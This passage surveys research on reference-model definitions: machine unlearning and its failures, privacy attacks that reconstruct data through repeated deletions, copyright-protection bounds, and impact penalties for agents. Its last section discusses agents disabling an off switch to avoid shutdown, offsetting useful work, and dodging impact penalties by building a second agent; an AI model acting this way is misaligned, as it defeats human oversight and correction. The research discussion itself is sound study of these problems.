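Inspecting the weights may not settle whether a model learned from the forget set, either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a technique called forging, which Thudi and colleagues described in 2022. Training proceeds in steps, each computed from a small batch of data. For a given batch, one can look for a different batch that leads to the same step, and the two need not share any data. A developer who replaced every batch containing records from the forget set could present a training history that omits those records but ends at the same weights, and then claim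 that no unlearning was necessary.

Bourtoule and colleagues noted that models trained on different data can have the same parameters. They therefore offer users the training algorithm as evidence of unlearning, since it guarantees the right distribution of models if the developer implements it correctly. An auditor would have to check how the developer produced the model, because the same weights could have come from training with or without the deleted data.

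### What a retrained model can still do

A model retrained without the forget set can still reveal information about it by generalizing from the remaining data, so never having seen the forget set doesn't guarantee that the model is safe. Bogen and colleagues point out that even if a developer deletes every example containing a particular phone number, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still produce it. They also imagine a developer removing one person's records but keeping those of many similar people. If a user gives the retrained model that person's address and a few demographic details, it may correctly infer something about their health. Byron's answers can reveal something about Ada in the same way, even after she withdraws from the survey.

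Liu and colleagues measured how often retraining fails to stop a language model from reproducing deleted text. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every document, gave the model the first 25 and checked whether it produced the other 25 word for word. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly completed 151,598 of these sequences. Liu and colleagues removed those sequences from the training data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

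Models retrained with only exact copies of the target sequences removed still completed up to about 40% of those sequences. A much stricter filter deleted any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. The model retrained on the remaining text completed about 1% of them, but this filter removed 31% of all the training text, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter.

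The surviving sequences mostly have ordinary explanations. Liu and colleagues searched for near-copies of a random selection of them and found some in every case. One survivor is a passage from a genealogy website about the origin and crest of the Irish McSweeney family. The site uses the same sentences for other surnames, so a model can fill in "McSweeney" without having seen that page. With the strictest filter, the survivors were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no cases of what they call creative generalisation.

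Most of this text is boilerplate that nobody would ask a company to delete, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how often private information would survive retraining. But the experiment shows that such information could survive when the forget set consists of particular strings, because paraphrases, quotations and slightly different copies of it stay in the training data.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that someone could exploit this. They took texts of about 1,000 characters that the models could not have seen, such as a recent blog post, and made many copies with about half the tokens replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters, once fine-tuned on these copies, could complete the original text word for word. A search of the fine-tuning data for long matching passages would have found nothing to delete.

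### Removing examples and removing a behaviour

Many researchers who work on unlearning are trying to get rid of a behaviour, such as helping people make weapons, and use a forget set to illustrate it. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that this is a different problem from deleting particular records, and that the two need different reference systems. They call the deletion of records "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a behaviour or concept:

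| Goal | Reference system |
|---|---|
| Untraining | The model retrained without the forget set F |
| Unlearning | The model retrained without F_full, which contains every training example of the behaviour that F illustrates |

A model that classifies shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. Its training data include many circles and very few stars, and the forget set consists of two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three examples still recognises circles, because it has seen plenty of others, but it may get the star wrong. Perfect untraining has the same result, whereas perfect unlearning of circles and stars would make the model fail on all circles and stars.

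If a model has not memorised any of the examples in the forget set, untraining may require no change to the model, while unlearning the behaviour may require a large one. A method that works for one goal can therefore fail badly at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on undoing the effects of corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining worked poorly when developers had found only some of the corrupted examples. The usual tests can also mislead, because membership inference may find no sign that the forget set was in the training data even though the model has kept everything it learned from similar examples.

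The second definition is hard to apply because someone has to specify F_full. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible in practice, and that a few examples do not determine which behaviour they are examples of. For a general ability such as detecting edges in pictures, they doubt there is any natural set of examples to remove. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the concept of Spiderman. Deleting only official pictures would leave photographs of people in costume, but deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would remove far too much.

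Developers who want a safe model can choose as their reference a model retrained without a set of known dangerous documents, but that model may have learned the same things from other sources. A model retrained without anything that contributes to the dangerous ability would be safer, but nobody can say exactly which data to leave out. Comparing a system with a reference was supposed to spare designers from listing everything bad in advance, but here they need such a list to define the reference.

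Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, agree that researchers have confused two problems, but they assign the names the other way round. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified set of data, with the model retrained without that data as the reference. They argue that goals such as refusing dangerous requests depend on a policy that somebody has to choose. For example, a company that wants its model to "forget" bomb-making must decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry, and the training data does not determine the answer.

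Their complaint is more about evidence than vocabulary. A common way to measure unlearning is to ask questions about the forget set and count wrong answers. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, even though a retrained model might answer some correctly from its remaining training data. The test can also fail to detect influence that the forget set still has. Suppose a developer trained a model on mathematical solutions copied from a competitor without permission, and must later remove their influence. If the model refuses to repeat those solutions but keeps the general skill it gained from them, it will pass the test and still differ from the retrained model.

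A good objection to this is that many companies and regulators care about what users can get out of a model, not what a retrained version would do. If a model never reveals someone's address, that person may not mind how the developer achieved it. Yoon and colleagues largely accept this objection. They agree that removing or blocking a behaviour is valuable and sometimes sufficient, but consider it a separate goal that needs its own tests. They also concede that the retrained model may not be what people want, since it can still answer from other sources and may invent an answer where it lacks information. If the aim is for the model to withhold the information whatever its remaining data contain, the retrained model is the wrong reference.

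### Matching outputs without matching the model

A developer who has the right retrained model can adjust the original until both give the same answers. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this removes the unwanted ability. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove its Korean ability. As the reference, they trained a second model of the same design on only the English text.

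Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages, until the KL divergence between their outputs was close to zero. For comparison, they trained a new model with random initial weights to imitate the English-only model in the same way. All three models now behaved almost identically. They then trained each model on Korean text for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same happened when they repeated the experiment with arithmetic, where they tried to remove the ability to multiply and divide.

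Imitation had therefore trained the bilingual model to behave as if it could not use Korean, but its weights kept much of what it had learned. The result shows why it matters whether one compares the models' weights or only their outputs. If two distributions over weights satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality, they still satisfy it after both undergo the same further training. The guarantee would cover even an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the forget set. Closeness between outputs gives no such guarantee, because further training acts on the weights. The difference matters most when a company publishes its model's weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, and much less when users can only ask questions.

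The comparison with the new model also led Lee and colleagues to a remedy. They suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a model with random initial weights to imitate the resulting model. The imitating model learned the wanted behaviour but was much slower to relearn the unwanted ability, in some cases nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

Training a new model takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the suppressed model's weights, then training the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. More noise makes the ability harder to recover, but the repair then takes more compute. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining takes and needed labels for only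 0.01% of the training data. These figures come from small models and simple tasks. They are evidence of how quickly an ability returns under the attacks that Lee and colleagues tried, but they don't establish a bound on the distance between two distributions of models.

### Deletions that expose other people

Even perfect retraining can harm people who never asked for anything to be deleted. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show this with a median, using the lower of the two middle values when the number of values is even. Suppose a dataset contains ten 0s, twelve 1s and one person's secret value, which is either 1/4 or 3/4. The published median is the twelfth of the 23 values in order, which is 1 whatever the secret is. If an attacker who contributed one of the 1s has it deleted, the new median is the eleventh of the remaining 22 values,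 which is the secret.

The company has satisfied exact unlearning, since the new median is the one it would have published had the attacker never taken part. Each median matches its own reference, but the definition does not limit what someone can learn by combining the two, which is how the secret value leaks. Researchers already knew that comparing results before and after a deletion can reveal the deleted record. The person who asks for a deletion can weigh that risk, but here the deletion exposes the value of someone else, who had no say in it.

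Cohen and colleagues credit earlier work with versions of the median example. One could object that an exact median reveals somebody's value even without deletions, so they looked for a task that is safe to perform once and becomes unsafe only when people can delete their data. They adapted an attack by Jain and colleagues on the function CountMod. Each record is a whole number from 1 to n, and CountMod counts the different values whose number of occurrences in the dataset leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing a record changes the result by at most 1, so a single release needs only a little noise to satisfy differential privacy.

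Suppose half of the numbers from 1 to n each belong to one other person, and the attacker wants to know which half. The attacker has contributed 3n copies of every number. The total count of 7s, for example, is then a multiple of 3 if nobody else has a 7, and one more than a multiple of 3 if somebody does. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks a group of numbers and deletes two copies of each. For these numbers the remainder becomes 2 if another person has the number, and 1 if nobody does. For all other numbers it stays at 0 or 1.
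2. The company publishes CountMod for the remaining data. This is now the number of other people whose values are in the attacker's group, plus some noise.
3. The attacker deletes one more copy of each number in the group, which restores the original remainders, and starts again with a different group.

The attacker has enough copies to ask about n groups. Dwork and Yekhanin showed earlier that answers to n suitable questions of this kind reveal almost all of the hidden data, unless the errors are at least on the order of √n. If n is 10,000, √n is 100, while a single release with an ε of 1 needs noise of only about 1. The attack therefore succeeds even though each release is private on its own.

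This attack is far-fetched in practice, because the attacker has to contribute about 3n² records to learn about n/2 others. Cohen and colleagues therefore constructed a different task, in which the number of blank marker records determines which questions about the other data the algorithm has to answer. By deleting markers, the attacker can get through all the questions, several at a time. Their main theorem is that some task can be performed once with strong differential privacy, but if the company updates the result by perfect retraining after each deletion, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The number of records the attacker needs to control can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

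The theorem applies to every sufficiently accurate algorithm for the task, so better engineering cannot avoid the problem. The task is artificial, and its privacy guarantee in this form uses a much larger δ than usual. With a smaller δ, the attacker needs more records. A simulation suggests that the danger extends to more ordinary tasks. In the simulation, an algorithm divided points on a line into two clusters and published the average of each. The attacker could shift the boundary between the clusters by deleting their own points. Whenever exactly one other person's point changed sides, the attacker could calculate its value from the averages, and this happened several times in a run.

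Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the people who remain. It returns to the method by which cryptographers define secure encryption. Let A(D) be the first published result, let y₁ to y_k be the deleted records, and let A(D, y₁) be the result after the first deletion, and so on. There must be a simulator, Sim, such that

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k))

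The simulator is given only the first result and the deleted records, and must produce a convincing imitation of the whole series of results. If it can, the later results give an attacker no information about the remaining people that the attacker could not have worked out already. Stronger versions of the test cover attackers who choose each deletion after seeing the previous result. The median fails the test because nobody can predict the secret value from a median of 1 and one deleted 1.

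By design, the definition does not cover what the first result reveals, and it does not require the company to delete anything. Cohen and colleagues observe that a company satisfies it even if it publishes a median once and ignores all deletion requests. The definition therefore cannot substitute for comparison with a retrained model, though a company could try to meet both standards.

For example, suppose a company publishes the sum of everyone's numbers plus random noise. If it retrained after each deletion by recomputing the total with fresh noise, an attacker could add back the deleted numbers and average out the noise. If it instead subtracts each deleted number from the total it has already published, the noise stays the same. Each new total has the same distribution as a freshly computed one, so this is exact unlearning, and the later totals reveal nothing more about the people who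 remain. However, anyone who sees the totals before and after a deletion can subtract one from the other to get the deleted person's exact number.

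## Copyright protection and the model that never saw the work

Under US copyright law, two poets who independently write identical poems each own the copyright in their own. A plaintiff alleging infringement must therefore show that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses these two requirements to define copyright protection for language and image models. For each copyrighted work in the training data, the reference system is a "safe" model trained without access to that work. If the deployed model stays close enough to the safe one, it should reproduce the work about as rarely as someone who had never seen it would by chance.

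They call this property near access-freeness. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the deployed model gives the answer y to the prompt x, and let safe_C(y|x) be the same probability for the model that never saw the work C. The deployed model is k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every answer y,

p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y|x)

This is a limit on max-divergence, measured in bits, so that each bit allows a factor of two. To get a bound on copying, let V be the set of all answers that are substantially similar to C. Adding up the inequality over every answer in V gives

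p(V|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(V|x)

If the safe model would produce something like C once in 10³⁰ attempts, a model with k = 20 would do so at most about once in 10²⁴. The proof works for any set of answers, so nobody has to define substantial similarity first.

Unlike differential privacy, the condition limits the ratio in only one direction and applies to a model's answers, not its weights. A model could store its entire training set and still satisfy the condition, as long as its answer probabilities stayed within the limit for every safe model. Satisfying the condition may therefore not be enough to protect the developer. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) considers what would follow if the model itself counted as a copy of the works that people can extract from it. Every new copy of the model would then also be a copy of those works.

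### Two models trained on separate halves

A developer could train one safe model for each copyrighted work, but there may be millions of works. Vyas and colleagues get by with two models. They split the training data into halves and train a model on each. If a work is in only one half, the model trained on the other half can serve as its safe model. For each possible answer, the combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

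p(y|x) = min{ q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x) } / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum over all outputs y of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, which equals one minus the total variation distance between the models on that prompt. Since the smaller probability is at most each model's own, p(y|x) is at most 1/Z(x) times the probability under either model, so k = log₂(1/Z(x)).

Suppose poem A is in the first half of the data and poem B is in the second. When someone asks for a poem about a river, each model reproduces the poem it has memorised half the time, and produces the other by chance once in a million attempts. Otherwise both models write new poems, and any given new poem is equally likely to come from either model.

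| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| Poem B | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| A new poem | 49.9999% | 49.9999% | 49.9999% | 99.9996% |

The smaller probabilities add up to almost exactly one half, so rescaling doubles them and k is about 1 bit. Each model on its own outputs a copyrighted poem half the time, while the combined model does so about four times in a million.

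The method depends on the two models memorising different works. Suppose both halves of the training data contain poem A, perhaps because a review quotes it in full, and both models output it half of the time and are otherwise identical. The combined model also outputs it half of the time. The distance between the two models is zero, but neither is a safe model for poem A, because both were trained on it. For works that appear in up to m training examples, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts, at least one of which must lack the work. Each model then has less training data, and the developer has to know m.

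They also describe a filter for a model trained on all the data. The filter draws an answer from this full model, and if the full model is more than 2^k times as likely to give that answer as either half-model is, it rejects the answer and draws again. To test the filter, they trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, plus many copies of two other pictures. With k set to 500, the filter rejected 3.5% of the full model's pictures, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures was a copy of either added picture.

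### A budget larger than the work

Even a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ can leave copying very unlikely, because a picture contains a lot of information. If the safe model produces a work with probability 2^(−S), the work's surprisal is S bits and the probability of copying it is at most 2^(k−S). The bound therefore restricts nothing once k reaches S. Vyas and colleagues estimate the surprisal of a typical CIFAR-10 picture at about 7,680 bits, so with k = 500 the chance of an exact copy would be below 2^(−7000). The estimate does not cover slightly altered copies, which can also infringe.

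*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. This model has 1.8 billion parameters and writes poorly, so the method lets a much more capable model, Llama 3.1 70B, influence its output within a KL budget. At each token, the method mixes the two models' predictions and gives the capable model as much weight as the remaining budget allows. At settings that removed at least three quarters of the capable model's excess copying from novels, about 53% of the claims in biographies generated with the method were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone.

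*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) examines how much of this protection the theorem guarantees. The budget grows with the length of the answer, so a limit of 3 nats per token, the setting He and colleagues used, allows 600 nats for a 200-token answer. A typical 64-token passage from a protected book had a surprisal of about 205 nats under the safe model. The budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758 passages in the test, so the theorem would allow the method to recite any of them with certainty. The drop in copying that He and colleagues measured is real, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Even at 0.5 nats per token, the theorem permits a 63% chance of reciting a typical 50-token stretch, because a KL limit restricts only the average log ratio.

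In a simpler method, k doesn't grow with the length of the answer. The developer generates n answers with the safe model and gives the user the best one. Any answer has only n chances to appear, so none becomes more than n times as likely as it is under the safe model. With 64 attempts, k is 6 bits. However, users never get anything better than the safe model can write, and the largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks has only 7 billion parameters.

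### Copying that the definition permits

Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can be near access-free and still reproduce its training data word for word. One of the proofs uses the method with two halves. Copyright protects the way a work expresses its ideas, but anyone may use the ideas themselves. Cohen imagines a training procedure that files each work under a description of its ideas, and a model that returns the work when a prompt matches the description. Someone who asks for rhyming advice about getting on in life and coping with fear and loneliness might receive the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

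On this prompt, the model trained on the half with the book gives the book a probability of 1 and everything else a probability of 0. The other model gives the book a tiny probability, say 2^(−1000). The smaller of the two probabilities is 0 for every text except the book, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the book with certainty. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets a separate k for each prompt according to how much the two models differ on it. On this prompt k is 1,000 bits, equal to the book's surprisal under the other model, so the upper bound on the probability of copying is 1.

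The filing system is artificial, but ordinary memorisation can have a similar effect if a developer combines the models token by token, as Vyas and colleagues did in an experiment with language models. Suppose one model has memorised a passage and gives each next token a probability of 99.9%, while the other gives it 10%. The combined model will choose each token at least 99% of the time, so it will reproduce 50 in a row with a probability of at least 60%. Cohen also describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators that used a modified version of the filter. Prompting with a picture's original caption produced a copy 0.40% of the time. Repeating the prompt and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64%.

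Requiring the same small k for every prompt rules out the Dr. Seuss example, but a user can still extract the training data by sending many prompts. In Cohen's example, the safe model answers every prompt with random bits, so its output doesn't depend on any copyrighted work. The deployed model answers the prompt "1" with the first k bits of its training data, "2" with the next k bits, and so on. The safe model would produce any particular string of k bits with probability 2^(−k), so the deployed model is 2^k times as likely to give its answer, which is exactly the factor allowed. A user who sends "1", "2", "3" and so on obtains the entire training set. Even if k is only 0.1, the model can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time, and a user who asks for the same bit about a thousand times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time.

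Even for a single prompt, a small k helps only if the safe model would not copy in response to that prompt. If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what people paste into it. But the safe model may also copy through no fault of the user, because near-copies of a work can remain in its training data. This happened when language models were retrained without certain passages and still completed them.

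### The user in the clean room

Cohen calls a training procedure tainted if a single fixed strategy can extract copies from its models, whatever dataset they were trained on. The strategy receives only the ideas of some work in the dataset, and must produce something substantially similar to a work in the dataset more than 99% of the time. People who follow the strategy cannot be to blame for the copying, since nobody knows the text of a work from every possible dataset. Near access-freeness allows tainted procedures, and Cohen argues that any meaningful definition of copyright protection must exclude them.

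The proposed replacement is based on the "clean room" used in reverse engineering. Engineers building a compatible product sometimes work from a description of what the original does without ever seeing the original, so any resemblance is the result of independent work. In Cohen's version, the user works with a model trained by the same procedure on data that excludes every item stemming from a particular copyrighted work c. The user may know anything, including the text of c, and may send any number of prompts before producing a finished work.

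- A user is **β-blameless** if, in the clean room for any work c, the finished work has a probability of at most β of being substantially similar to c or to any copyrighted work from which nothing in the training data stems.
- A training procedure is **(κ, β)-clean** if every β-blameless user who works with the real model has a probability of at most κ of producing something substantially similar to any copyrighted work.

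Near access-freeness compares two models' answers to one prompt, while this definition compares what a user ends up with in two versions of the whole process, so it covers leaks that build up over many prompts. A user who pastes in a poem and asks for it back would copy it in the clean room too, so the definition doesn't protect that user. Someone who asks for rhyming advice would almost never end up with Dr. Seuss's text in the clean room, so if the real model outputs it, the training procedure fails the definition.

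### What differential privacy needs from the data

The limit that differential privacy sets on the influence of one training item carries over to anything users make with the model. If only one item in the data stems from c, the real model can raise a user's chance of copying c by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ, compared with the clean room. Let N be the number of copyrighted works from which something in the data stems. Cohen adds up the risk over these N works, then adds β for all other copyrighted works:

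κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

With an ε of 5, 200,000 works and a negligible δ, κ is about 30 million times β. A novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a risk of 10% would need about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (Cohen gives larger values of β for these two cases, but they do not follow from the formula.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, and only the low end of that range is enough for the toast. The theorem is more useful for smaller datasets. With 20,000 works and an ε of 2, a user with a β of 10⁻⁹ would have a risk of about 0.015%. The sum also overstates the risk because it counts every work in the data, including works the user will not copy, such as the Cat in the Hat when the user wants a realistic picture of a bird.

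The harder requirement is that no two items in the dataset stem from the same copyrighted work. Cohen calls such a dataset golden. It may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of that cover, but not both. It may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright. Removing duplicate files is not enough, because someone has to judge which items share expression that copyright law protects. That judgement is needed even for licensed items, since a licensed adaptation contains expression from the original that a model could copy without permission. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items would be expensive but feasible, and that building one large enough to pretrain a large model is hopeless.

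Cohen therefore suggests fine-tuning as a more promising application, but this has the same weakness as private fine-tuning after unprotected pretraining. If the definition covers only the fine-tuning data, the clean-room model has memorised the same novels as the real one. A user who unknowingly gets a page of one of them from the real model could also get it in the clean room, so the definition counts that user as blameworthy. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover such users, whom Cohen meant to protect.

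No one, not even the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits having no good argument that people can avoid the influence of works they know, except that they seem to do it every day. For settling disputes, Cohen proposes a simpler rule that makes the provider pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can at least examine.

### Copying from somewhere else

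Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, argue that near access-freeness gets the law wrong. Independent creation is a defence, but people who did copy a work cannot excuse themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and somehow composed it anew would be an author. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann add that someone who copied the ode from this second author, whom they call Shmeats, could not plead that they would have copied Keats instead. Accidental copying is no excuse either, and a court held George Harrison liable for reproducing the melody of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", although it found that he had copied it subconsciously.

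Cohen agrees that near access-freeness would fail as a legal defence. If an output is substantially similar to a work in the training data, the defendant had access to that work through the model, whatever a hypothetical safe model would have done. The bound can still make such outputs rare, and *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) also identifies this as its value. Clean-room protection would be no better as a defence, because US law generally holds people liable for infringement even if they did not know they were copying. Cohen's argument is about who ought to pay, given that users cannot reliably tell whether an output infringes.

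*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that any approach that limits the influence of each training item is too strict, because the law lets authors draw freely on facts, ideas and works that are out of copyright, and sometimes on protected expression. For example, the rap group 2 Live Crew used large parts of the lyrics of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" in a parody, and the Supreme Court ruled in the group's favour. A model that has to resemble one that never saw the song could hardly write that parody.

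A developer might try to avoid this by choosing a safe model that was trained on the song and produces only lawful parodies of it. But the deployed model also has to stay close to the safe models for all other works. If one of those was not trained on the song, the parody will be very unlikely under that model and therefore under the deployed model too.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues also consider these limits too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model indirectly. Andy Warhol made 16 works based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the singer Prince. A model trained on Warhol's pictures could infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if her photograph was not in its training data.

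Cohen accepts these points but calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man. Cohen's aim is to find conditions sufficient to prevent copying, which may be too strict but not too lenient. Cohen therefore requires a golden dataset, which could include Goldsmith's photograph or one of Warhol's pictures, but no more than one of these 17 works. This requirement answers the charge of leniency only where someone can trace which works derive from which. The excess strictness also has a drawback, because Ramesh and colleagues found that private training makes models worse at learning rare facts, and copyright does not protect facts.

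## Impact measures and the agent that does nothing

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot learns to knock it over to save a second. AI researchers call this damage a side effect. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need others for the lamps, the cables and anything else the robot could harm.

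An impact measure is an attempt to cover all side effects at once. It compares the world with a reference state, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had stayed still. In the version used by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s_{t+1} is the resulting state, and s′_{t+1} is the reference state. The deviation measure d gives the distance between s_{t+1} and s′_{t+1}, and β weights the penalty. The designer can choose the reference state and the deviation measure separately, and each choice can cause different problems.

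A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Cooking an omelette requires breaking eggs, so an agent that must never do anything irreversible could not cook one. With a suitable β, the agent would break eggs to earn the reward for an omelette but would not break the vase just to save a second.

An agent penalised for its impact will accept any penalty if the task reward is large enough. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore put an upper bound on the task reward. Their AI maximises u − μR, where u is the task reward, R is the total impact and μ is the weight on impact. The AI's best plan must score at least as well as doing nothing. If doing nothing has no impact, the R of that plan cannot exceed the range of u divided by μ. With u between 0 and 1 and μ at 100, R is at most 0.01.

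### Three reference states

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in a gridworld, a simulated world of a few squares. It represents a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square and doesn't need to touch the sushi. But once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, and the agent is penalized as if it had caused damage. To avoid the penalty, the agent takes the dish off the belt. Researchers use the term "interference" for an agent preventing changes it did not cause.

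An inaction baseline uses the world without the agent's actions as the reference. The agent then has no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer eats it in that world too. Armstrong and Levinstein's reference is a world in which the AI never starts. They imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the futures it expects if the signal gets through with those it expects if the gas blocks it.

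KL divergence would be infinite here whatever the AI does, because a world with a running AI is impossible if the AI never started. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and leave out any variable that directly reveals whether the AI is on. One of their candidate measures is

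R = max_w | P(V_w | on) − P(V_w | off) |

where V_w is a complete list of the variables' values in world w. Taken literally, this formula can miss a great deal. With billions of variables, each complete list may be extremely improbable whether the AI is on or off, so R can be close to zero even when the two sets of futures hardly overlap. Total variation distance avoids this by comparing sets of lists, and a limit of 0.01 on it would stop the AI from raising the probability of any event described by these variables by more than one percentage point.

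That limit would also block a cure for cancer, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to exempt chosen effects. In one example, two AIs help aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each acts as if the other were switched off. Under that assumption the laser would miss, so each AI's answer counts as low-impact.

The inaction baseline creates a different bad incentive, called offsetting, in which the agent collects a reward and then undoes its own useful work. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, and removing it earns 50 points. The vase is then intact, but in the reference world it breaks, and the impact measure penalizes the agent for that difference at every remaining step. If the penalty is 2 points a step and 15 steps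 remain, the agent can avoid up to 30 points of penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a **stepwise inaction baseline**, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once, for taking the vase off the belt. From then on the reference state contains an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

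This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing at the last step would not have saved it, so the reference state also contains a broken vase. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens if the agent stays idle from a given state onward. The agent runs one rollout from the state where it dropped the vase and another from the state where it did not, and is penalized for later differences between the two.

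Repeated changes are also a problem, because the reference state moves with the agent. If the reward at each step slightly exceeds the penalty, the agent can go on changing the world indefinitely. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty per step would grow as the changes accumulated.

### Reachability and attainable utility

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the reference state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which averages the loss of access over all possible states:

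d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max( R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 )

S is the set of all states, and R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. In the basic version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it cannot. Suppose a world has 100 states, all reachable from the reference state, and an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it to the right leaves 90 states reachable, while pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck, leaves 50, so the penalties are 0.1 and 0.5. If neither push can be exactly undone, the simpler measure gives a penalty of 1 for both.

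Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

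Turner and colleagues divide this by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅) and multiply by a weight λ. Breaking a vase hampers every goal that involves the vase. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers intended, even if it is not in the set.

Relative reachability counts only losses, while this penalty also counts gains so that it penalises an agent for avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch an agent off, disabling the off switch increases what the agent can achieve compared with doing nothing, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalise that increase.

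The formula works as intended here only with rollouts. Suppose an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, staying on forever is worth 250 points. An agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second, so its prospects are worth 249 points. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1 point. With a rollout that simulates the agent staying idle for several steps, the comparison is with an agent that people have switched off, and the penalty is far larger.

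Both measures depend on what the *agent* can do. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes Armstrong's argument that an agent could get around this by building a second agent to act for it, because the second agent's new powers would not count as a gain for the first. Measures based on the state of the world avoid this problem but need some account of which changes matter. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

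### Results in small and larger worlds

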